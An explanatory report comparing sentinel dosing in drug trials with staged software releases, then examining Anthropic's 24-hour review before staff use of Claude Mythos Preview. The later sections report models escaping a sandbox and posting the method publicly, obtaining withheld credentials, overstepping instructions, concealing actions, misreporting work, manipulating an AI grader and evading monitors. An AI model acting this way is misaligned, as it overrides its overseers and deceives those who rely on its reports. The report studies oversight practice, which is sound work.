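Treating people in pairs reduces the number of waits between treatments, which shortens the trial. The Royal Statistical Society's working party considered a cohort of 12, half of them on placebo. If the clinic treats them one at a time in random order, it needs 11 waits. If it treats them in six pairs, each with one person on the drug and one on placebo, it needs five. Pairing makes it easier to guess who got what, because there are 64 possible arrangements instead of 924, but the working party thought this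 mattered more for judging mild side effects than for catching dangerous ones.

Nobody knows *p* beforehand, so staggering can be much more valuable than the average risk suggests. The working party compared Smith, the researcher who sees a 1% chance that a drug harms 80% of people, with Jones, who is certain that the risk is 0.9%. If six people take the drug at once, both expect about 0.054 people to be harmed. If the six take it one at a time, Jones expects 0.053 and Smith expects 0.016, so staggering prevents about 2% of the harm that Jones expects and 70% of the harm that Smith expects. Staggering mainly protects against the small chance that a drug harms nearly everyone.

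The working party suggested judging whether a trial is acceptable by the expected number of serious harms, taking early stopping into account, because the average risk per volunteer can be manipulated. If the limit on average risk were one in 10,000 and a drug carried a risk of one in 5,000, a sponsor could meet the limit by recruiting a second volunteer and choosing at random which of them got the drug. The expected number of people harmed would be the same. Staggering doses reduces that number, but not the first volunteer's own risk.

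### When the harm appears after the next exposure

All these benefits depend on the harm appearing in time. If the clinic doses people at a fixed interval and the harm takes a known time to appear, the number who have had the drug by then is:

1 + (time to onset ÷ interval), rounded down, up to a maximum of *n*

With six people dosed a day apart, a harm that appears after 12 hours reaches one person. If it takes two and a half days to appear, three people have had the drug by then, and if it takes more than five days, all six have. Almost any serious wait between volunteers would have been long enough to reveal the harm in the TGN1412 trial in London, but the harm in the Rennes trial took five days of dosing to appear.

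The time a harm takes to appear usually varies, so staff may recognise only a share *q* of harms before the wait ends. In a group of *n* people who each face a risk *p* of harm, a single sentinel then prevents an average of *q*(*n* − 1)*p*² harms. With six people and a 50% risk, that is 1.25 harms if all harms show in time, about 0.13 if a tenth do, and zero if none do.

The share also depends on whether volunteers mention their symptoms. A clinic can measure blood pressure itself, but it usually learns of a headache only if the volunteer mentions it. Many volunteers join for the money, and a symptom can end their participation. For *To report or not to report*, McManus and Fisher (2018) interviewed 131 American volunteers about how they decide what to disclose, because of concern that volunteers routinely withhold information.

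The working party recommended waiting between participants at least until the drug's concentration or effect was expected to peak, and perhaps, early in a trial, until the concentration had fallen to a low level. *Translating stem cell research to the clinic* recommends also waiting long enough for slower harms to appear, but this can become impractical. The Scientist's *Phase I trials need improvement* reported a warning that staggering could mean waiting weeks for some harms. With three weeks between people, a cohort of six would take 15 weeks to dose.

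Repeated dosing makes the choice harder, and specialists disagree about it. At the 2018 meeting described by Breithaupt-Grögler and colleagues, 57% of 63 respondents had used a sentinel group in a repeated-dose trial. If single doses had already covered the same levels, 19% of 68 respondents said sentinels were needed, 16% said they were not, and the rest said it depended. If the repeated doses went higher than the single ones, 74% of 46 said sentinels were needed. The Rennes trial is a strong argument against relying on that distinction, because the fatal dose of 50 milligrams a day was half the largest single dose people had taken.

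### How often volunteers come to serious harm

Researchers have tried several times to count serious harms in early trials with healthy volunteers. The first five rows below come from the Royal Statistical Society's review of older surveys.

| Record | Participants | Serious harms |
|---|---|---|
| British drug companies' own units, up to 1984 | 18,671 | 5 (0.03%) |
| Outside units working for those companies | 8,753 | 9, including one death (0.10%) |
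| British survey, October 1986 to September 1987 | 8,163 | 3 (0.04%) |
| One company's unit in France, 1986–1995 | 1,015 | 9 (0.89%) |
| European contract research units, 1991–1998 | 65,205 | 128 (0.20%) |
| Pfizer's units, 2004–2011 | 11,028 | 34 (0.31%) |
| Review of trials published 2008–2012 | 9,747 | 15 (0.15%) |

The surveys defined harm differently, so the differences between rows mean little. The French unit's nine cases, for example, included six people who felt ill and lost consciousness. Some volunteers also took part more than once, and the older surveys counted them each time.

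The Pfizer study is the most informative about causes. It covered 394 trials in Belgium, Singapore and the United States, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. Bonate and colleagues report that 11 of the 34 serious events were related to the drug, seven to study procedures and 16 to other causes. One of those 16 was a case of dengue fever, according to Penn Today. Nobody died or had a life-threatening reaction. The last row comes from the systematic review *Risks of phase I research with healthy participants*, as summarized by Bonate and colleagues. The review covers only published trials, so it may miss some of the worst ones.

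Drug-related serious harm in Pfizer's units therefore affected about one volunteer in 1,000. If such harms occurred at random, with the same risk in every trial, dosing six people one at a time instead of together would spare about one person per 67,000 cohorts from serious harm. Almost nobody would think that worth five extra waits per cohort.

But an average of one in 1,000 could also come from a few drugs that harm most of the people who take them. The Royal Statistical Society's freedom of information request covered 49 first-in-human studies in healthy volunteers that the British regulator had authorised. The regulator knew of serious unexpected reactions in only one, the TGN1412 trial, where everyone who received the drug had them. One trial in 49 is not a reliable rate, because the Society's working party made its request in response to that trial, but the example does show how an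 average can mislead when harms are concentrated in a few drugs.

Bonate and colleagues cite the working party for a serious-harm rate of 1.9% to 7.6% in the 1990s, but that is the share of trials with at least one serious event. Read as the share of people harmed, it would make early trials look far more dangerous than the table suggests. The working party had guessed that about 150 of 2,000 to 8,000 trials had such an event. The underlying count was 171 serious events among 81,471 volunteers, or 0.2%.

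Repeated-dose trials have a much smaller record. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* (Jung, Braun and Wensing, 2020) pooled 12 such studies run by one Bayer department between 2006 and 2019, in which 370 men received an active drug. Even if none of them had been seriously harmed, the average risk of serious harm could still have been as high as 0.8%.

These records also show how often a sentinel would raise a false alarm. Serious events are so rare that a clinic can pause for every one, even though two thirds of those in Pfizer's units had causes other than the drug. Milder symptoms are harder to use as warnings. Bonate and colleagues cite more than one mild adverse event per volunteer, and a median of 46 moderate events per 1,000 volunteers. A clinic that stopped at the first moderate event would therefore halt roughly a quarter of its six-person cohorts,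 so most clinics will wait for a clearer sign of harm.

### Evidence about sentinel dosing itself

Nobody seems to have measured how many people sentinel dosing has protected. There also seems to be no well-documented case in a first-in-human trial where a sentinel became seriously ill and the rest of the cohort escaped because they had not yet been dosed. The usual example is the TGN1412 trial, which had no sentinel. Bonate and colleagues accept that a sentinel would have spared the other men in that trial, but are unsure whether one would have done so in the Rennes trial.

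Cases where a sentinel protected other volunteers would be easy to miss. One sick volunteer and a cancelled cohort attract little attention, and companies have rarely published adverse events from early trials. Surveys that count harms usually leave out the trial design, so readers can't tell whether the person harmed was a sentinel. In 2006 the British regulator could not easily match trial designs with serious reactions, because its databases had no common identifiers. It at first refused the working party's request because of the cost. The working party wanted regulators to publish designs and harms together every year, which would also be a good way to look for such cases.

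Without such data, sponsors use sentinels quite differently. *A first-in-human phase I study to evaluate the safety, tolerability, and pharmacokinetics* reports a flu drug trial in which investigators dosed a sentinel pair in the lowest-dose group and watched them for 72 hours. If that group did well, the plan allowed all ten people in each higher-dose group to start at once. *Phase 1 safety, tolerability, pharmacokinetics and pharmacodynamic results of KCL‐286* reports a trial of a drug for spinal cord injury in which investigators used a sentinel pair in all 13 cohorts and dosed the other participants up to seven days later. If the cohorts ran one after another, a week's wait in each would add three months. In their German consensus paper, Schultz-Heienbrok and colleagues favour a sentinel in every cohort unless the sponsor can justify leaving one out.

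Bonate and colleagues would reserve sentinels for drugs with particular warning signs, such as a new mechanism, permanent binding to the target, effects that rise steeply with dose, or doubtful animal models. They see little need for one when the body converts the new drug into an approved one. The arithmetic is consistent with this, because such familiar drugs are very unlikely to cause a reaction in most people. But they overstate how rigid the European guideline is, since it already lets a sponsor omit a sentinel for a scientific reason. Their approach also relies on developers recognising what they don't know. TeGenero believed its monkeys were a good model, so under this approach only other warning signs, such as the new mechanism, would have been grounds for using a sentinel.

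Other specialists are trying to make the decision more systematic. In *Letter to the editor of the Brit J Clin Pharmacol*, Hinder and Sinha (2025) praise one such effort, by Heuberger and colleagues, partly because it also covers later trials that use untested exposures or durations.

Comparing past trials with and without sentinels would probably be misleading. *A Meta-Analysis of Adverse Events in the Phase I Clinical Trials*, which covers 65 trials and 3,194 participants at one British unit, looks at how adverse events relate to the type of drug and how people received it. Researchers could analyse sentinels in the same way, but sponsors are more likely to use them for drugs they consider risky, so trials with sentinels might show more harm even if the sentinels were protecting people.

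A randomised test would avoid that bias by assigning whole trials to staggered or simultaneous dosing. Suppose that one new drug in 500 would seriously harm everyone in its first cohort. To expect ten such drugs in the simultaneous group, researchers would need 5,000 trials in each group. Bonate and colleagues count 2,162 phase 1 trials worldwide in 2022, many of them not first-in-human, so the test would take more than four years even if it used every phase 1 trial in the world. With six people on the drug in each cohort, the ten harmful drugs would seriously harm 60 volunteers in the simultaneous group, about 50 of whom would have been spared by staggering. An ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve such a test.

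## Staged software releases: CrowdStrike in 2024 and GPT-4o in 2025

Software companies can learn much more about staggering than drug researchers can, because they release changes far more often than researchers start trials and can usually undo a change that goes wrong. Many send each change to a small share of their machines or users first. Engineers call this a canary release, after the canaries that miners used as an early warning of toxic gas.

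### How a canary release works

*Canarying Releases*, a chapter by Google engineers, defines canarying as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. The machines or users that get the change are the canary, and the rest stay on the old version as the control. Both groups handle real work while software compares them. If the canary's error rate is too far from the control's, the software pauses the release and restores the old version, or calls an engineer. If the rates are similar, the change goes to more machines.

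Suppose a new version of a website fails on 20% of requests. If it handles only 5% of the traffic, the share of all requests that fail is:

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%

The monitoring has to report the two versions separately, because an engineer who watched only the total might take that 1% for ordinary noise. Comparing the whole site before and after the change is a poor substitute, because people use a website differently on a Monday than at the weekend.

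Google sets no standard size or duration for a canary. It has to handle a representative mix of requests and preferably run at a busy time, since some faults appear only under heavy load. A company that releases daily can't run each canary for a week. For slow jobs, such as encoding video, the canary should last at least as long as one job. By that standard, a company testing AI agents on two-day tasks would need to wait at least two days before giving them to more staff.

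The choice of measurements matters as much as the waiting time. Google's engineers suggest using perhaps a dozen at most, starting with the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes. If the limits are too strict, frequent false alarms lead staff to ignore the canary or switch it off. Meta's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* describes a written test plan that specifies the machines, the percentage, the waiting time and the healthy values. This plan serves much the same purpose as the stopping rules in a trial protocol.

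Canary releases have two weaknesses that matter for AI agents. First, the canary and the control often share databases and other systems, so a bad change can damage both groups, and a comparison may show little difference between them. Google therefore recommends absolute limits as well. Agents running on an old and a new model may likewise edit the same code. Second, Google's calculation of the benefit of canary releases leaves out incidents such as data leaks, which a company can't reverse by restoring the old version. It also can't recall an email that an agent has sent to an outsider.

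### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs deep inside Windows and starts early when a computer boots. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. One kind, new versions of the program, went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

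Small data files, which tell the program what new attack techniques to look for, did not go through these stages. CrowdStrike regarded them as configuration data rather than code and wanted to release them quickly because attackers keep changing their methods. After an automated check, it sent them straight to customers.

CrowdStrike released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch in a version of the program released that February. The definition for one type of detection rule called for 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because the rules used in testing and the first four live rules accepted any value for the 21st input. One of the two new rules in July required a particular value, so the program tried to read an input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. The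 automated check had passed the file because it was also designed for 21 inputs.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that by then it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the world total. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) reported that the outage disrupted airlines, banks, media and healthcare.

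Withdrawing the file protected only the machines that had not yet received it. Some of the others kept crashing before they could download the good version, so people had to repair them by hand, following instructions like those in Calian's *Security Bulletin CrowdStrike Windows Crashes Related to Falcon Sensor* (2024). About 99% of Falcon installations on Windows were back online by 29 July.

A canary release would almost certainly have caught this fault. A machine with the new file crashed the next time Windows sent the program a certain kind of routine notification, so a single test computer would probably have revealed the problem. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one in a thousand of the machines that eventually crashed, and stopped there, about 8,500 would have failed.

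CrowdStrike had released the program itself in stages, but its staff and the early adopters missed the mismatch because no live rule yet depended on the 21st input. CrowdStrike lists the success of the earlier rules among its reasons for releasing the July file. An AI company could make a similar mistake by introducing a model in stages and then giving every agent that runs on it a new tool on the same day.

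CrowdStrike now sends each new rule to a canary group and then to successively wider groups, which it calls rings. After each step it waits to collect data on crashes, false detections and slowdowns, and it reverses the change if it finds a problem. Customers can also choose when and where they receive the files. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) listed the extra stages as complete by 6 August, less than three weeks after the outage, so they can't have been very hard to build. The company doesn't give ring sizes or waiting times in its description, so it is difficult to judge how much protection the stages provide.

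### What canary releases catch and miss

Some of the best measurements come from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where engineers start hundreds of releases a day. Releases pass through three smaller environments before full production. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that monitors the service for faults, identifies the release that probably caused them, and can stop it.

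During eight months of use in 2018, the system caught 155 critical failures in releases of the software that hosts customers' virtual machines, and no bad release of that software caused a major outage. Of the suspicious releases it blocked, 99.2% had not yet reached full production. This figure does not measure what share of all faults the system caught.

Across more than 1,200 regional releases for the services that manage the cloud, the system raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. It caught 37 of 39 known faults, or about 95%. Li and colleagues put this figure at 99.8%, but that seems to be the share of approved releases that were sound. The system missed one fault because the logs were incomplete, and the other because the broken component reported only general time-outs.

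Most catastrophic faults at Azure appeared within an hour of a release. The system looks for these with a quick analysis and for the rest with a slower one that covers 30 days. In one case, computers crashed between 24 and 72 hours after a network update, and the system still identified the update as the cause. With these checks, releases took less than half as long as before, partly because managers no longer had to clear every suspicious alarm by email.

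Waiting between stages is much less useful without a good way to detect faults. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, describes how CloudKitchens, which processes food orders, used to release software to three regions in turn, 60 minutes apart. Engineers could stop a release if they noticed a problem, but many bad releases still reached the third region. The company then built an automated canary system, which blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. That was 82% more than in the previous quarter, while the number of canary releases rose by only 28%. Better detection probably explains much of the difference, although a rise in faulty code would have the same effect. Dauginis and Chen don't say how many bad releases got through, so the share caught is unknown.

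They do describe faults the early version missed. If an update accidentally deletes a function, the canary has no measurements of that function to compare with the old version's. An update that changes a data format can even make the canary look healthier than the control, because only the new version can read the new format. The company now also follows orders from start to finish, to catch faults that would not show up in any single service.

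At first, any failed check at CloudKitchens reversed a release, and false alarms frustrated the engineers. The company now has three levels of response. A failure on a well-tested check reverses the release at once, a failure on a less proven one alerts the responsible engineer, and a failure on an experimental one is only recorded. A check that performs well at the second level moves up to the first.

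People can still overrule a warning. When Azure's system stopped one release in its canary regions, the team responsible insisted from experience that its change hadn't caused the faults, and the release manager asked to bypass the decision. The system stopped the release again at the next stage, for the same reason. The team then investigated, found that its change was to blame, and had a fix in place by the time customers reported the problem. Many Azure teams have since adopted a policy of not entering a new region without the system's approval.

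### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Users reported that it supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

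OpenAI explained the launch decision a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025) had found the company's first account "relatively thin" but compared this one to a good postmortem of an outage.

Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company then gave the model to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of users on the old version. The people who tried the new model seemed to like it.

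Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said the GPT-4o update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The update had good test results, and OpenAI launched it despite the testers' impressions. The company later called this "the wrong call".

A larger user test would probably not have helped. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and believes this made the model more likely to agree with users. The user test relied partly on the same ratings. A model that has learned to please users will tend to get good ratings from them, however many try it. Calculations of how likely a small first group is to reveal a harm also assume that someone recognises the harm when it happens, and many users may have found these conversations pleasant and not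 noticed any harm.

Burns (2025), an engineer at Microsoft, points out in *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models* that it is rarely clear whether a new model is working or broken. Some answers get better and others worse, so a company has to measure the change across many conversations. That makes it hard to write a stopping rule as simple as the one CrowdStrike could have used, which was to halt the release if a few computers crashed.

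OpenAI completed the launch too quickly for early users to warn the rest, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing on Friday. It was not clear to the company until Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring it could not undo any decisions that people had already made on the model's advice.

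OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to consider blocking a launch over issues such as deception, unreliability and personality, even if user tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

These changes address the main failure. The experts, a small first group, gave a warning, but nothing required OpenAI to investigate it before going ahead. Under the new policy, such a warning can stop a launch. But the policy doesn't specify how many testers must object, how serious their concern must be, or who decides, so managers under pressure could still dismiss a misgiving as too vague.

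Experts may feel that many new models are slightly off when the models are in fact fine, and OpenAI has not published how often this happens. An automatic veto could therefore block many harmless updates. A pause like CloudKitchens' second level of response seems more workable. For example, if two testers independently reported an unexplained change in behaviour, the launch could wait up to three days while a named person investigated. In April 2025, such a pause would have taken less time than OpenAI spent launching and withdrawing the update.

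GitLab's *Code Suggestions Model Rollout Guide* comes closer than most published software practice to a staged rollout among staff, but it has a similar gap. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, recommends giving a new code-writing model first to its AI coding team and other interested staff. It requires a rollout to all staff before any general release, which should preferably reach a rising percentage of users. Staff send comments to a designated place at each internal stage, but the guide sets no waiting period and doesn't say what comments would stop the rollout.

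## Anthropic's 24-hour window for Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2026, Anthropic made its staff wait 24 hours for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, while a small group tested it. This is the closest published case to a staged rollout inside an AI company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published on 7 April, describes what the testers did, what they found and what they missed.

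### Why Anthropic added the step

With earlier models, staff could use a snapshot as soon as Anthropic judged it ready, based on capability and safety tests run during training. They could immediately run it as an agent in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, including in auto mode, where software screens the agent's actions so that a person doesn't have to approve each one.

Anthropic changed this because early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be far more capable than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The company worried that the model might damage internal systems or act against the company's interests from inside them.

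Anthropic imposed the delay because of a jump in capability, not because the model behaved worse. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 in tests of its inclinations, so a company that delayed only the models that tested badly would have given it to everybody immediately. Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but leads clients on harder and more remote climbs. Staff also tend to give a more capable model longer tasks and check on it less often.

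### What happened in the 24 hours

During the window, Anthropic kept the first usable version of the model out of its agentic tools and restricted it to a small testing group. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. These included:

- an automated audit, in which software puts the model through many invented situations, and a second version of the audit that suppressed the model's evaluation awareness;
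- tests of whether the model could evade safeguards, and whether it was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities;
- measurements of how much reasoning it could do without writing anything down, where a monitor could read it;
- a replay of a week of real prompts that staff had given to coding agents, with monitoring software checking the results;
- a review of its recent behaviour in training;
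- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The team combined the results into one recommendation, which the company's research leaders reviewed before allowing agentic use. Wider internal use began on 24 February, after a one-day delay and six weeks before Anthropic announced the model.

Anthropic had a small first group of testers, a fixed waiting time and an identified decision-maker. It calls the exercise a coarse "go/no-go check" but doesn't report a stopping rule, meaning a result that would have led to a "no". It also doesn't describe a group of staff who got access after the testers but before everyone else.

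The window was also less like dosing a sentinel than like running one more round of laboratory tests before dosing the whole cohort. A sentinel gets the same dose as the rest of the cohort, but Anthropic didn't allow ordinary agentic work with the model during the 24 hours, and this was the use that worried it most. The replay came closest to real work, but recorded prompts can't fully reproduce a session in which an employee responds to what the model has just done.

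### What the testers found

The testers found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and they recommended going ahead. Under pressure, it still refused to help steal its weights or the cryptographic keys. In one test, someone had planted malicious instructions for the model, and it told the user about them instead of following them.

They also found some reasons for concern. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It could do more reasoning without writing it down, which made it more plausible that a model like this could plan something harmful and leave no readable trace. It also sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by claiming to have completed steps it hadn't or submitting mathematical proofs it knew were wrong.

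Going ahead despite these findings was probably reasonable, since none showed that the model was likely to cause serious damage. But Anthropic was about to rely on monitoring, and the testers had just learned that this model was somewhat better at avoiding a monitor. In a drug trial, such a finding might lead to closer observation or a smaller next cohort. Anthropic doesn't say whether the research leaders attached any conditions to their approval.

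### What appeared only in use

In the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. Nearly all, including the most severe, involved early versions of the model that staff used while training continued. The 24-hour review had missed the most concerning kinds of behaviour.

In one incident, a researcher was testing an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that was already in internal use. A simulated user told the model to try to escape from a sandbox and send the researcher a message. The model escaped and emailed the researcher. Without being asked, it then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. It had not gained access to its own weights or the company's internal systems.

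Other incidents happened when staff gave the model ordinary tasks. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it stopped all similar ones, including other people's, despite warnings to be careful. It published internal technical material on a public site, which the employee had not wanted. In several cases it obtained login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from it. It also tried to conceal its actions a few times. In one case, it came across the exact answer to a question by a forbidden method and reasoned that its final answer should not look too accurate.

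After investigating, Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to finish its users' tasks by unacceptable means, with no hidden goal. If so, the 24-hour review was right in its main conclusion that the model wasn't working against the company, and most of the trouble came from its being too determined to complete its assignments.

Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know how much risk these early versions posed when it first gave them to staff, and that this kind of surprise "sets a concerning precedent". There had been some warning during training, when the model tried to get around network restrictions to download data and take a shortcut. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Anthropic had seen behaviour loosely like the later incidents while monitoring training and was somewhat concerned, but staff could not tell whether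 it would carry over to real work. TeGenero's investigators were in a similar position when two cytokines rose in their macaques.

### Why a day of testing missed them

Anthropic later reviewed the exercise and gave several reasons why it fell short. The behaviour it worried about most occurs in long agent sessions, and its automated auditor has difficulty simulating very long sessions convincingly. Many of the worst actions are rare, so testers need many sessions to see one. A small group can't give the model as many kinds of work as the whole staff will. With only 24 hours, the testers concentrated on the most blatant failures. The company also decided that it should rehearse its tests on an earlier snapshot next time, to fix technical problems first.

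A longer window would have solved only some of these problems. It would have given testers time to look for subtler failures and run longer sessions. But it would not have helped much with rare behaviour unless testers also ran many more sessions, because a few thousand responses will probably contain no example of something that happens once in 10,000.

Unlike the harm in Rennes, Mythos Preview's worst behaviour seems to have depended more on the amount and kind of work people gave the model than on time. Several hundred employees might have seen within a day behaviour that ten testers might have missed for a month.

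Anthropic points out that restricting access to a few people during a test conflicts with trying the model in varied settings. Any staged rollout faces this difficulty, because keeping the group small limits both the damage the model can do and what the company can learn.

Anthropic shared early versions of the model with some external users in a small pilot, and these partners reported no serious incidents of this type. Inside the company, where many more people were using the model, there were dozens. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because software was searching Anthropic's internal records for misbehaviour, whereas the pilot's findings came from partners' reports. Still, someone who had seen only the pilot results would have thought the early versions much safer than they were.

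Evaluation awareness may also have hidden some problems. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and found signs, in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested. The testers had tried to allow for this by suppressing that awareness in one version of the audit. Anthropic considers the rate low enough that it still has a reasonably full picture of the model's behaviour, but accepts that making tests realistic remains a problem.

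### How often monitoring caught misbehaviour

Anthropic used software to find many of the later problems by reviewing records of internal use after the fact. It reports most of the rates as a share of completions, which are single responses from the model. A long agent session contains many completions.

| Behaviour in internal use | How often monitoring found it |
|---|---|
| Getting around a restriction to complete a user's task | Under 0.01% of completions |
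| Starting another agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Under 0.01% of completions |
| Clear dishonesty, such as planting a software flaw and then reporting it as a discovery | Under 0.0002% of completions |
| Putting confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open | Under 0.0002% of completions |
| Trying to manipulate an AI system that was judging its work | Fewer than 10 cases |

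These rates are upper limits, equivalent to at most 100 cases of getting around a restriction and two of clear dishonesty per million completions. Anthropic doesn't give the total number of completions alongside the rates, so an outsider can't work out how many cases there were.

The rates also look lower per completion than they would per session. If each completion carried a 0.01% risk, independently of the others, a session with 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of at least one case. An employee who ran several such sessions a day could expect to see a case within a few weeks. The true rates may be well below these limits, but a rate that looks negligible per completion can still matter to a company whose agents work all day.

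Most attempts to get around a restriction were obvious and not very effective. They were most common when the model lacked the access it needed for a task, or when an outage or a bug blocked it. Testers can create such situations on purpose. A review that gave the model hundreds of tasks it had no permission to finish would probably reveal more about this behaviour in a day than one that used the same number of ordinary tasks. Anthropic has since added tests for reckless actions, but it still finds these actions hard to evaluate fully outside real use.

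Anthropic also used what it learned to adjust the model's training at several points and to add software controls after the model had exposed confidential information. Monitoring found no clear case of dishonesty or concealment in the final version, though that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. The employees who used the early versions therefore helped make the model safer for the outside partners who received it in April. But monitoring mostly detected problems after they had happened, so outsiders might already have read something the model published by the time Anthropic found out.

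Limited permissions provided some protection in the meantime. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), released on the same day as the system card, reports that staff used Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent but did not let it manage access controls. The model could otherwise do most of the things needed to cause the harms Anthropic was assessing, so the company could not rely on limited permissions alone.

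In the update, Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant risks with this model, but it thought the processes were not rigorous enough for more capable ones. It estimated that the overall risk from misalignment was very low, but higher than for earlier models.

### Whether Anthropic kept the window

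Anthropic said the test was worthwhile despite what it missed, and that it would repeat the test for future models. It also promised rehearsals and more tests inside the agentic tools that staff use. The public record only partly shows whether it has done so.

The next major model, Claude Mythos 5, came out in June 2026, along with Claude Fable 5, a version for general use with more safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two describes substantial internal use of snapshots before release. Unlike the Mythos Preview card, it has no section on a review before internal use, and its description of how staff used the model doesn't mention one. The same is true of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July.

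Anthropic may have kept the step without mentioning it. A system card is mainly about the model that customers will get, and the company may not have thought a routine internal check worth repeating there. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has about a page on a "Pre-internal-deployment review process", so some kind of review had apparently become part of the company's procedures by then. The system cards don't show whether it still took 24 hours, or whether a larger group took part.

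Anthropic made some of its tests more realistic. For the Mythos 5 assessment, auditors used real sandboxes and the company's own code, and the model seemed to have trouble telling these tests from ordinary use. That should help with one of the weaknesses of the February review. The tests still lack variety, however. When Anthropic had Mythos 5 check a draft of the Opus 5 assessment against internal discussions, the check found that the automated audit had covered little of what happens when one agent directs others. Anthropic plans to include such settings in future.

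Anthropic has continued to find incidents during internal use. Monitoring again found Mythos 5 getting around restrictions in under 0.01% of completions, about as often as Mythos Preview. Several Mythos 5 agents accidentally sharing a workspace began shutting down one another's programs and disguising their own. An early snapshot of Opus 5 guessed passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service. Testers with only 24 hours might not think to test either situation.

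Whether there is a review matters most for a model that never leaves the company. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic had an internal model, Model 2, more powerful than its best public one. *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's description of Model 2 as better than Mythos 5 in some areas, worse in others and slightly more capable overall. Only staff will use it, so Anthropic will not have a later public launch at which to decide again who should have it.

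Anthropic introduced the 24-hour review window because of an unusually large jump in capability. By its own account, the step up to Model 2 was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. A company that held reviews only after large jumps could make a series of small improvements without ever holding a review. Anthropic's promise was broader, since it referred to future models in general.

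### Outside judgments

Few outsiders seem to have commented on the window itself. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, welcomed it in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, which calls the review an important detail that others had overlooked. Anthropic's own criticism of the window is still the most detailed.

Other commentators have focused on Anthropic's wider case that its models are safe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that Mythos Preview looked highly aligned by the standards of language models. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), his review of the August report, he accepts that internal pilot use is valuable evidence if the company monitors it properly, but doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. He points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times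 and broke into real websites on three occasions. He says Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had similar doubts. According to Axios, Anthropic's August report had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined that estimate for METR. Its best guess was also that the risk was low, but it attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

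They found the report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and were not sure the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. METR made small changes to the wording and method in response to the company's comments but did not change its conclusions.

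METR's doubts about monitoring affect how much protection the 24-hour window offers, though METR was not assessing the window itself. Anthropic let the whole staff use Mythos Preview after a single day because it expected monitoring to catch what the testers had missed. Monitoring did catch a good deal, but if it is weaker than it looks from outside, other incidents probably went unnoticed and the published rates are too low.

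## Pauses and restarts at OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026

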